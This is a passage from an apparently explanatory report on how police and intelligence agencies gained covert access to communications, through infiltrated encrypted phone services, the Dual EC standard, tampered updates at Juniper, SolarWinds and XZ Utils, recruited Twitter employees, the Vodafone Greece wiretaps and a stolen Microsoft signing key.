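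A French court authorised the operation, and Dutch experts helped carry it out. *EncroChat* (Lassalle and Lannier, 2026) describes how police used malware to collect data from the phones. With access to the phones themselves, police could read messages however well the service encrypted them in transit. The cybersecurity site Security Affairs dates the access from 1 April 2020. Police read many of the messages in real time, according to the announcement reproduced in Eurasia Review's *Dismantling Of Encrypted Network Sends Shockwaves Through Organized Crime Groups Across Europe*.

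EncroChat's operators discovered the intrusion on 13 June and told their customers to throw away their phones. By then the operation had run for more than ten weeks, and the police had collected the messages that prosecutors would use for years. Of the four services, only EncroChat is known to have had an operator who warned customers during the operation.

Many EncroChat customers left because the police had penetrated it, and moved to Sky ECC, a larger service run from the United States and Canada. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, estimated that 170,000 people used Sky ECC and exchanged about three million messages a day. French police had already been intercepting traffic at its servers, also in Roubaix, since June 2019, according to Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026).

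Police could not at first read the messages they intercepted from Sky ECC. Dutch specialists later developed a way to decrypt them, and from mid-February 2021 investigators could follow about 70,000 users live. An Italian court said the method diverted the traffic through a server run by the French authorities, according to *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026), published by the Joint Defense Team, a group of defence lawyers.

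After police raids in France, Belgium and the Netherlands on 9 March 2021, Sky ECC denied that anyone had breached its platform. It blamed a cloned system set up by an unauthorised party, as Cimpanu reported in *Dutch and Belgian police take down encrypted criminal chat platform Sky ECC*. The company may have believed this, but its denial shows that a vendor's assurances are worth little when the vendor cannot see the whole system.

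Ghost was much smaller and older than ANOM. Its creator started it about nine years before police closed it in September 2024. French police traced the creator to Australia, and an international taskforce began to target the service in 2022. The administrator regularly sent software updates to customers' phones, and the Australian Federal Police's *AFP Operation Kraken charges alleged head of global organised crime app* explains that officers modified those updates to infect the phones. A news agency report on SpaceWar dates the first altered updates to 2022, so police had access for about two years.

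Updates normally protect users by fixing flaws, and a customer who refused them would have been exposed to other attackers. The Ghost operation worked through updates, as did the attacks on general software makers described in the next section.

| Service | Police access | Users | Messages | Arrests or charges | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANOM | October 2018 to June 2021 | More than 12,000 devices sold | 27 million | 800 arrests by June 2021 | An anonymous blogger raised doubts in March 2021 |
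| EncroChat | April to June 2020 | 32,000 to 66,000, depending on the count | 115 million conversations | 6,558 arrests by June 2023 | The operators, on 13 June 2020 |
| Sky ECC | June 2019 to March 2021, live from February 2021 | About 170,000 | Hundreds of millions | 30 arrests in the Netherlands in the March 2021 raids | No known warning; the operator denied a breach afterwards |
| Ghost | 2022 to September 2024 | Nearly 400 devices in Australia | 162,000 in Australia | 52 people charged in Australia | No known warning |

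Most of these totals come from the authorities that ran the operations. The EncroChat arrest total is from Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023), and the Ghost totals are from the Australian Federal Police. The count of Dutch arrests over Sky ECC is from Openbaar Ministerie's *New blow for organized crime* (2021), a joint statement by Dutch prosecutors and police.

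The sources disagree about some basic numbers. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024) give 32,000 EncroChat users in 122 countries, while Lassalle and Lannier write that police collected data from over 66,000. Belgian police alone claimed to have intercepted about one billion Sky ECC messages, but Eurojust's *New major interventions to block encrypted communications of criminal networks* (2021) gives hundreds of millions. In Australia, Balani counts 921 ANOM phones, while iTnews's *High Court upholds retrospective legal fix for AN0M surveillance sting* gives 1,650 users.

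### Why wary customers trusted the phones

Customers relied heavily on personal recommendations. A trafficker who bought an ANOM phone from a known associate could be fairly sure that the associate was not a police officer, but could not infer from this that the software was secure. The distributors believed in the product, which probably made them more convincing than undercover officers would have been.

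The distributors also appeared to protect customers from the police. When officers seized a phone, its owner could ask a distributor to erase it remotely. Erasing an ANOM phone could hide messages from those officers, but the FBI already had copies.

The software gave customers few ways to check any of this. A message looked the same whether or not the app had also sent a copy elsewhere. Published accounts of the four services mention no independent audit that customers could have read. A criminal would also have struggled to commission one, since a reputable security firm might have refused the work or reported the client.

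A single audit would not have protected the customers of all four services. An audit of Ghost before 2022 would have found nothing, because police had not yet altered it. An inspection of a Sky ECC phone might have missed interception at the servers. ANOM was the easiest of the four to catch by examining a phone, because its app copied messages from the beginning.

In March 2021 an anonymous blogger who had examined an ANOM phone called the service a scam and wrote that the phone communicated with servers in the United States and allied countries. The post later disappeared. Customers could easily have dismissed it as an attack by a competitor. Sky ECC closed the same month, and its former customers were in a hurry to find a replacement. They may also have assumed that the police had failed to break any service still running.

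The number of people who used these phones shows that a strong motive to check a product is not enough without the means to check it. It is not known how many criminals were too cautious to buy such phones, because police counted only users and nobody has counted those who considered ANOM and turned it down.

### What courts have held about the evidence

Courts have mostly allowed prosecutors to use the messages. Some decisions, including the Australian rulings on ANOM, depend on exactly how the police copied the messages.

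Australian prosecutors have charged 392 people in connection with ANOM, according to AAP's *Bad news for alleged criminals nabbed in AN0M app sting*. Two of them, known as CD and TB, argued in 2022 that police had illegally intercepted their messages. Police had warrants under laws on surveillance devices and criminal investigations, but the two men relied on a separate law against intercepting messages as they pass over a telecommunications system. The trial judge decided that ANOM's copying of messages did not count as interception, and South Australia's Court of Appeal agreed in 2024, as 11 St James reports in *South Australian Court of Appeal rules AN0M messages were not illegally intercepted*.

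The High Court, Australia's highest, agreed on 7 November 2024 to hear an appeal. Two weeks later the government introduced a bill declaring that police had obtained the messages lawfully and had not intercepted them in transit. It became law in December. In *CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025), the judges unanimously upheld the new law on 8 October 2025 and found that the appeal no longer had any purpose, so they never decided whether ANOM had intercepted the messages. Balani argues that the court looked mainly at the form of the law and gave limited weight to its practical effect on the trials. The case shows that a parliament can retroactively change the legal limits a company depends on to keep its own government out.

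The UK dispute over EncroChat was about whether police had taken messages from storage or during transmission. The court admitted the messages as evidence, according to the technology site DIGIT.

German prosecutors obtained EncroChat data from France through European Investigation Orders, which authorities in one EU country use to request evidence from another. In *EncroChat* (2024), decided on 30 April, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a prosecutor may request evidence that another country already holds without first meeting the conditions for collecting it. But a court must be able to review whether the authorities respected the suspects' fundamental rights. A country that infiltrates phones on another's territory must also notify that country, which may object. Judges must disregard evidence that is likely to weigh heavily in the case if the defendant has no proper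 chance to comment on it.

Even so, a German trial judge later excluded EncroChat messages, reasoning that permission to request the data was not permission to use it without a German court's approval. Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible* reports that the judge also criticised France for collecting data across Europe, not just from the roughly 300 French users. Germany's highest courts have been more favourable to prosecutors. The Federal Court of Justice and the Federal Constitutional Court both accepted ANOM evidence in 2025, following their earlier reasoning on EncroChat, according to *What Remains of the Ordre Public in Transnational Surveillance*.

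Defendants have had more success arguing that they cannot check the evidence. Courts outside France usually decline to judge what the French police did, and a person on trial elsewhere may have no standing in a French court. On 9 October 2026 a court in Catanzaro, Italy, excluded Sky ECC messages for this reason and acquitted the defendants of every charge that depended on the messages alone. Defence lawyers had also complained that Italy received only spreadsheets, with gaps between messages and some accompanying data missing. The judgment is not final.

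A Spanish Sky ECC case failed after similar complaints. The defence had spent more than four years asking for the original server data, which the Spanish investigators themselves never received, according to VICE's *Sky ECC*.

The Court of Justice is considering whether France must let such defendants challenge the operation there. France's highest criminal court referred the question in September 2025, in the case of a man prosecuted in Germany. Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC before the CJEU* (2026), written by lawyers involved in the case, reports that France, Sweden and the Czech Republic oppose such a right, while Estonia and the European Commission support it. Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, has sided with the defendants. The judges often follow this advice but had not ruled by 5 December 2026. A separate Sky ECC case against Norway has been before the European Court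 of Human Rights since at least May 2026, according to Fair Trials (2026).

Biondi did not find that the French operation was illegal or the messages unreliable. Crimesite notes that even if the court follows the opinion, defence lawyers might not receive the technical information that France has so far withheld. Until they do, outsiders will have to rely largely on the police's account of how they penetrated Sky ECC.

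## Weakened standards and tampered software updates

Most organisations get their encryption from ordinary products rather than cipher machines or special phones. The makers of these products follow public standards and send out regular updates. An agency that weakens a standard or tampers with an update can reach everyone who uses those products without owning the company or winning over its managers. Both methods are forms of supply-chain compromise.

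The evidence here is weaker than for Crypto AG or the encrypted phones. Nobody has leaked an internal history of these operations, and no police force has had to defend them in court. Much of what is public comes from outside researchers who analyzed the software and from reporters quoting unnamed officials and employees.

### How a standard can carry a weakness

Encryption software constantly needs random numbers, especially for keys. Computers have few sources of true randomness, so the software uses a method called a generator to stretch a small amount of it into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret internal number, its state, and updates it as it runs. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the numbers that follow.

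Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC* that most developers rely on standards bodies to choose a random number generator, because judging the published designs takes too much time. If the standard is weak, companies that follow it carefully will build the weakness into their products.

The Dual EC generator uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. A hidden number links the two points. As far as is publicly known, nobody can work it out from P and Q alone. But someone who picks the number first and uses it to create one of the points can recover the generator's internal state from a short piece of its output and predict the rest. The output looks the same to everyone else whether or not anyone knows the number.

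### What the standards bodies knew about Dual EC

The US standards agency NIST adopted Dual EC in June 2006 as one of four approved generators. The published documents did not name the NSA as its source, but John Kelsey, one of the standard's two listed authors, later confirmed that the NSA had provided it.

Kelsey had asked about the constants in October 2004. Don Johnson, who had presented the design at a NIST workshop that summer, replied that Q was in essence a public key with a matching private key. He added that Q could be generated another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The alternative would have made it much harder for the designers to know the hidden number. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

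Two people at the cryptography company Certicom discovered the problem by January 2005 but apparently did not tell ANSI, the US body developing a parallel standard. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft did tell ANSI that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. NIST then added instructions on how users could generate their own constants, but advised against doing so and would certify only products that used the approved ones.

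The United States also brought Dual EC into the international standard. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved a draft without it. The US delegation objected to the whole draft and supplied a 153-page replacement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included Dual EC in the standard it published in 2005.

Dan Shumow and Ferguson made the problem public at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They noted in their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, that the standard did not explain where Q came from, and showed what someone who knew the hidden number could do. They did not accuse NIST of planting a backdoor. That November, Bruce Schneier brought the warning to a wider audience in a Schneier on Security post, *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence anyone had the secret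 numbers, and kept Dual EC in the standard.

By 2013 dozens of commercial encryption libraries included Dual EC, even though many cryptographers had assumed the matter was settled. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and its output was slightly biased, so there seemed to be no reason to choose it.

### The 2013 disclosures and the payment to RSA

In September 2013 The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. It said the agency had written the standard, pushed it on the international body and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse".

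NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC. In April 2014 it removed the algorithm from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence in the algorithm (NIST 2014). Experts NIST asked to review the affair concluded that NIST lacked independence and had followed the NSA's wishes uncritically, according to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency’s cryptography ‘back door’, say scientists*.

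One reason Dual EC survived emerged in December 2013. Citing two sources familiar with the contract, Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in BSafe, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year.

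Reuters also reported that RSA adopted Dual EC before NIST had approved it, and that the NSA won approval partly by pointing to the generator's early use inside the government. Former employees said that business managers had handled the deal and that most of the company's research group had already left. Several believed that government officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as a security advance.

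RSA denied ever signing a contract with the intention of weakening its products. It said that it chose Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption, and that after the 2007 warning it relied on NIST to settle the question. A commentary from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, accepts that RSA probably did not know of the flaw when it made the deal. But NIST never told anyone to make Dual EC the default, so its approval could not explain why RSA kept that default for six years after the warning.

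The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it kept the hidden number. Richard George, a former technical director there, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said that the agency wanted the generator for its own use, that it expected everyone else to avoid something so slow and ugly, and that others were free to use different constants. This account is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA and the rule that only the approved constants could be certified. The circumstantial case for deliberate sabotage is strong, but outsiders have only the reporters' descriptions of the most important memos.

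### Juniper, where an intruder changed the constant

Juniper Networks, a US maker of network equipment, sold NetScreen firewalls. The firewalls also created virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites such as a company's offices. Customers included major banks, large telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department.

In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the software that ran these devices. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, examined the two flaws Juniper had disclosed. One let an intruder log in as an administrator. The other, which depended on Dual EC, let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic without accessing the device.

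*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) compares dozens of versions of Juniper's software and traces the problem to an October 2008 release that added Dual EC. Juniper used its own Q instead of NIST's and meant to pass the output through a second generator that would hide any pattern, but a programming error kept the second generator from running in the default configuration. Other changes in the same release made the weakness easier to exploit. From then on, anyone who knew the hidden number behind Juniper's Q could have read customers' traffic.

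As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), citing three Juniper employees and a former senior intelligence official, reports that the Defense Department had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Some engineers knew of the 2007 warning and were uneasy, but the company went ahead because NIST had approved the generator and the customer was important. *Spy agency ducks questions about 'back doors' in tech products* (Menn, 2020) describes a 2016 message in which Juniper told a researcher that it had added Dual EC to meet a "customer requirement", without naming the customer.

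In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with a different one, changing little else except the value that a built-in test expected. Juniper shipped the change to customers in official releases that August and September. After that, whoever knew the new hidden number, presumably the intruder, could decrypt the traffic, and anyone who knew the old one no longer could.

Juniper had noticed a break-in that year. According to Bloomberg, Juniper's investigators learned that hackers had copied the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, and assumed this was ordinary theft of trade secrets. The hackers returned soon afterwards and reached a server where Juniper prepared new releases, but the investigators missed this. Juniper told the FBI and the Defense Department about the intrusion but played down its importance.

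In October 2013, after the Snowden stories, Juniper told its customers that ScreenOS should not be vulnerable because it used its own constants and a second generator. But the second generator was not running, and Juniper had been shipping the intruder's constant for more than a year. When Juniper found the change in 2015, it at first just restored its old constant. It removed Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

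### Who attacked Juniper

In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" but did not name the country. Two people familiar with the case told Menn that investigators had concluded that the Chinese government was responsible. Bloomberg named APT 5, a hacking group linked to that government, citing two people involved in the investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation. No government has formally made the accusation, so the attribution rests on unnamed sources and a document that the public has not seen.

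Even some of the dates are uncertain. Bloomberg's sources say the hackers added the administrator password in 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in a release from April 2013.

How much anyone used the access is also unknown. No victim other than Juniper had come forward by 2021, and Juniper told customers they had no way to tell whether someone had decrypted their traffic. Others besides the Chinese hackers may have been interested. A 2011 document leaked by Snowden indicated that the British agency GCHQ, with the NSA's knowledge, had ways into at least 13 NetScreen models.

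### A backdoor that changed hands

NSA officials use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that only their agency can exploit. Dual EC with its original constant seems to fit, since exploiting it requires a secret number that outsiders cannot calculate. The intruder at Juniper replaced the constant and so did not need that number.

Juniper told Wyden that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. This may be true of the break-in itself, since the hackers gained access to the source code by other means, but Dual EC affected what they could do next. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding such a capability to a program that lacks one usually requires many invasive changes, each of which a reviewer might notice. ScreenOS already contained nearly all of the code the hackers needed.

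The researchers established that the design of ScreenOS made it possible for someone to read its traffic secretly, and that an intruder gained that ability. But Juniper chose its own Q and has never explained how, so it is not publicly known whether the NSA or anyone else could read the traffic before 2012. The popular account, in which China stole an American backdoor, therefore goes a little beyond the evidence.

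The NSA seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Three former intelligence officials told Menn that the agency must now weigh the possible damage before it seeks a backdoor, and arrange for some kind of warning if an adversary finds and exploits it. The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report covering Juniper, but later said it could not find the document.

### SolarWinds and the tampered updates

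SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor and manage their networks. Orion needs wide access to those networks, so an attacker who controls it is well placed to reach the rest of a customer's systems.

The attackers were exploring SolarWinds' network by January 2019, according to chief executive Sudhakar Ramakrishna, quoted in Dark Reading's *SolarWinds CEO* (2021). That autumn they tested whether they could add code to Orion without anyone noticing. They then planted a program on the servers that built Orion, and it inserted their code before SolarWinds signed the finished product. The tampered versions came out between March and June 2020 and looked like routine updates. FireEye, the security company that later exposed the attack, called the hidden code Sunburst. It could lie dormant for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, which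 made it harder to link to the update.

About 18,000 of SolarWinds' roughly 300,000 customers downloaded a tampered version. The company later estimated that the attackers had used Sunburst to hack fewer than 100 of them, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. Those hacked included at least nine US federal agencies. Bloomberg's higher total of nine agencies and at least 100 companies also covers victims that the same hackers reached by other methods.

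The operation probably lasted longer because it had few victims. Each active intrusion gave a security team another chance to notice the attack, and the attackers took that risk only where they expected valuable information. The 18,000 downloads are therefore a better measure of the attackers' opportunities than of the harm they did.

### The signs that investigators missed

FireEye found the operation because it was a victim. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, later said that the security staff had noticed that an employee's account had two phones registered for logging in. They called the employee, who had registered only one. The company investigated and found that intruders had stolen the hacking tools it used to test clients' defences. It eventually traced the break-in to Orion, warned SolarWinds and made the attack public in December 2020.

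The US Justice Department had come close to finding the compromise more than six months earlier. In late May 2020, its staff noticed that a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar outside system, as Wired reported in 2023. They suspected a flaw in Orion and contacted SolarWinds, pointing to a particular file. Wired's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* describes how SolarWinds' engineers searched their code but found no vulnerability. After weeks of messages, the two sides stopped corresponding without an answer.

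The security firm Volexity had a similar experience. It wrote in December 2020 that it had investigated a break-in at a US think tank that summer and suspected the Orion server, but could not establish how the attackers got in. Each investigator had part of the evidence, and nobody combined it until FireEye examined the software itself.

Another warning came from Vinoth Kumar, a security researcher, who said he told SolarWinds in November 2019 that anyone could find a password for its download site online. Krebs on Security (2020) reported his claim soon after the attack became public. Nobody has shown that the attackers used that password, so his warning is weaker evidence of a missed chance than the Justice Department's discovery.

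### XZ Utils, a volunteer project infiltrated over two years

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. The following year several little-known accounts complained about the project's slow pace and urged Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, with the authority to publish new versions.

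In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions containing a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the usual way of logging in to a server remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was testing database software when he noticed SSH logins taking about half a second longer than they should. He tracked down the cause and reported it on a public mailing list on 29 March. By then the affected versions had reached mainly test releases of Linux, so most servers never ran them.

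Many security specialists suspected a state because of the operation's patience and skill, but nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name. A criminal group or a determined individual could also have spent two years winning the trust of an overworked volunteer.

### Why certificates and signatures did not help

A certificate under NIST's programme means that an accredited laboratory has tested a product against the standard. Certification could not protect anyone from Dual EC, because the weakness was in the standard. The laboratories also missed faults they were supposed to catch. ScreenOS passed certification based on its second generator, which never ran. A laboratory also approved a version of the encryption library OpenSSL in which Dual EC did not work at all. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the library failed its own built-in test whenever a user switched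 Dual EC on.

More testing of the output would not have exposed the change at Juniper either. Checkoway and colleagues found that the numbers produced with the intruder's constant appeared indistinguishable from those produced by earlier versions. A tester would have had to ask where the constant came from, and Juniper has never explained the origin of even its original constant.

A digital signature does not reveal tampering that took place before signing, so the altered versions of Orion carried genuine signatures. At Juniper, the intruder changed the source code and, in the company's words, "bypassed security measures that protected the integrity of the code". Jia Tan did not need to bypass the signing process, because signing releases was part of a maintainer's job. Reading the project's public code would not have been enough to catch the backdoor, because part of the code that activated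 it was only in the packaged releases.

Installing updates promptly, normally good advice, put SolarWinds customers at greater risk. Some escaped the attack because they had downloaded the tampered Orion update but not installed it, or because they ran Orion on a network with no outside connection, where the hidden code could not reach the attackers.

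## Recruited employees and break-ins at communications companies

If a company's employee can already look up what an intelligence agency wants, the agency can pay that employee, or break into the company and use similar access itself, without tampering with the company's product. Attackers have used these methods at a social network, a mobile phone company, an email provider and many telecom operators. In each case they relied partly on access that existed for legitimate reasons.

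### Two Twitter employees and the Saudi royal court

Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, in November 2013 to promote the service in the Middle East and North Africa, where about half of its users were in Saudi Arabia. He helped celebrities, officials and other prominent people who wanted a verification badge or complained that someone was impersonating them. He checked these requests with a tool called Profile Viewer, which showed the email address, phone number and IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection) behind a username. The lower-court rulings collected in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) describe how an aide to the Saudi royal family gained the use of Abouammo's access.

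In June 2014 Abouammo arranged a tour of Twitter's offices for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. One of the visitors was Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now crown prince. The two met again in London that December, and Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. Twitter barred staff from accepting gifts worth more than $100. The two men also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

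About a week later, Abouammo looked up @mujtahidd in Profile Viewer. He did so on six more days over the next ten weeks. In February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Binasaker sent two more payments of $100,000 each after Abouammo left Twitter in May. When the first of these arrived in July, Abouammo wrote back, "Need anything from Twitter?"

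Investigators never recovered a message in which Abouammo passed on anyone's details. He and Binasaker used WhatsApp, which encrypts messages, and prosecutors relied on the sequence of requests, lookups and payments. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of fraud, conspiracy, money laundering, falsifying a record and acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. It acquitted him of five other fraud charges.

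The second employee, Ali Alzabarah, was a site reliability engineer, one of the people who keep the service running, and could see much more user data than Abouammo. Abouammo introduced him to Binasaker, and the two met in Washington on 14 May 2015. A week later Alzabarah began looking up @mujtahidd. According to the criminal complaint, quoted by Middle East Eye, he accessed the data of more than 6,000 users between 21 May and 18 November. Saudi police had already asked Twitter about at least 33 of those accounts through official channels.

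According to the US Supreme Court appendix, a witness told the sentencing judge that her brother, a Red Cross worker in Saudi Arabia, had used an anonymous account to mock the government. She said the authorities detained and tortured him, and that he has since disappeared. In summarizing her testimony, the appeals court did not say how they identified him, so the summary does not prove that they used information from Twitter.

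Neither man had a senior job or worked in security. The known payments to Abouammo were $300,000 plus the watch, and he said the money was for consulting work after he left. Even if all of it was for user data, the sum is well below the $1 million that RAND assumes for an operation by a crime syndicate. Recruiting an employee can therefore be cheap for a state, although this sum doesn't include the time Saudi officials spent on the relationship.

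### How the Saudi operation came to light

Twitter received a warning in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. Managers questioned him that December, and he left for Saudi Arabia with his family the next day. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* adds that he asked his Saudi contacts to help him escape and resigned by email during the journey. He then went to work for Mohammed bin Salman's foundation.

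The public learned about Alzabarah from The New York Times on 20 October 2018. The FBI knew that the article would reveal its investigation, so it sent two agents to Abouammo's home in Seattle that day. Abouammo told them that the watch was worth about $500. He then went upstairs for half an hour to fetch an invoice for his consulting work. The file's metadata showed that he had created it while he was upstairs.

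Twitter's logs had recorded Abouammo's lookups since December 2014. They helped prosecutors convict him more than seven years later but did not stop him while he worked there. Peiter Zatko, who led security at Twitter from 2020 to 2022, alleged after the company fired him that it barely monitored insiders and gave about half of its 10,000 employees access to live systems and user data. If his allegations are accurate, Twitter's controls on insiders were still weak five years after Alzabarah left.

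The judge sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison. In December 2024 an appeals court upheld all the convictions he had challenged but ordered a new sentence. On 11 June 2026, in *Abouammo v. United States*, the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for the false invoice because he had created it in Seattle and prosecutors should not have tried him for it in San Francisco. The ruling did not address his conviction as a Saudi agent or the evidence about Twitter's data. Alzabarah remains beyond the reach of the US courts.

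### Vodafone Greece and the police wiretap function

Phone companies can listen to their customers because most governments require it. When police in Greece obtain a warrant, the company's staff enter the phone number into a management program, which instructs a switch, the computer that connects calls, to send a copy of each call to a police line. The program lists the wiretaps staff have requested and the switch lists those running, so an auditor can compare the two lists and find any wiretap that nobody authorised.

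Early in 2003, Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, installed an update from Ericsson, the Swedish maker of its switches, that included the function for tapping customers' calls. Vodafone had not bought the management program normally used to control that function. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, uses parliamentary testimony and technical documents to reconstruct what followed.

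In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders installed hidden software on three of Vodafone's switches, and in October they added a fourth. The software used the switches' wiretap function to send copies of calls to mobile phones that the intruders had registered over the summer. It tapped about 100 people, including Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife; the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice; the mayor of Athens; peace activists; and an employee of the US embassy.

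Vodafone encrypted calls on the radio link between a phone and the nearest mast but not inside its own network, so the intruders could copy conversations as they passed through the switches. Investigators found no recordings, so the number of calls anyone listened to is unknown.

The software was about 6,500 lines long and hid from the commands technicians used to check the switches. Few programmers knew Ericsson's specialised language well enough to write it. Many of those who did worked in Athens, because a local company, Intracom Telecom, had developed software for these switches for 15 years. Prevelakis and Spinellis think help from someone inside Vodafone would have made the first steps much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence of such help.

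The intruders were discovered because they updated their software on 24 January 2005 and the new version stopped some text messages from getting through. The switch generated automatic failure reports. Vodafone assumed there was a technical fault and asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson examined saved copies of the switch's memory, where it found the list of tapped numbers and then the intruders' software. It told Vodafone on 4 March.

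### How Vodafone lost the evidence

Vodafone's chief executive ordered the software removed on 8 March. This protected customers but probably alerted the intruders. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that the police could otherwise have located the phones receiving the copied calls and perhaps caught the people using them. Vodafone told the prime minister's office on 10 March but did not directly contact the police or the independent agency for communications privacy.

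Vodafone then lost much of the remaining evidence through routine maintenance. In July it upgraded two of the three servers that controlled access to the switches, which erased their access records. It also destroyed visitors' books from one site after the usual six months. The switches had kept their own detailed logs for only five days, because billing data took up the space. The privacy agency later fined the company €76 million.

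The day after the software was removed, Costas Tsalikidis, who ran network planning at Vodafone, was found hanged in his flat. Some people suspected that he had helped the intruders, and others that someone had killed him because he had discovered them. Neither theory has been proved. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that Greece had failed to investigate his death adequately.

Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say in 2007 who was responsible, but they reported a popular theory that a US agency had run the operation because of fears about terrorism at the Olympics. Greek investigators later linked some of the phones to the US embassy, and in 2015 a Greek judge issued an arrest warrant for a former CIA officer who had served there. The Intercept (2015) examined a possible NSA role. The accusation against the officer has not been tested at trial, so the evidence that a state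 was responsible is weaker than for SolarWinds, where the US government formally blamed Russia.

The wiretap function is relevant whoever used it. Steven Bellovin's *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) recommended that everyone who designs or runs such systems study how the logs exposed the intruders, since logs kept for ordinary maintenance may matter for security. Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* noted at the time that Bellovin, a computer scientist, and Matt Blaze, another security researcher, also warned that built-in wiretap functions attract abuse. Governments need such functions because a phone company without them may be unable to carry out a warrant. A Greek decree on wiretap procedures took effect on 10 March 2005, the day Vodafone told the prime minister's office about the taps. Vodafone ordered the missing management program that October.

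### The stolen key to Microsoft's email

When someone logs in to email in a web browser, the provider issues a token, a piece of data that confirms who they are, and signs it with a secret number called a signing key. The email system checks the signature and opens the mailbox, so the user does not have to enter a password for every message. Anyone who steals the key can create valid tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

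In 2023 a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen key to read email held by Microsoft. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major cyberattacks. Microsoft cooperated with the inquiry, though many of the board's other sources are anonymous.

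Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for personal accounts such as Hotmail, and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced these keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams that an old key was still active. Because of a separate flaw, the email service for businesses and governments also accepted tokens signed with the key. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

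The group used only a small part of this access. It entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the secretary of state travelled to Beijing. Microsoft believes that the group limited its targets to reduce the risk of discovery, much as the SolarWinds attackers had.

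### How the State Department noticed

The State Department detected unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023, about a month after the first known intrusion. It paid for Microsoft's more expensive G5 licence, which included a log of each time a person or program opened mail. The department's analysts had used the log to write an automatic alert called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

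Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen a password or infected a device. The company took about ten days to discover that they were creating their own tokens with one of its keys. It disabled the key in late June and soon saw the group try to regain access with phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their login details.

Most victims did not have the log, and buying it would not have been enough without staff to interpret it. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging but could not provide records it had never collected, so the department depended on Microsoft to tell it what the hackers had done, even though the theft of Microsoft's key had made the intrusion possible.

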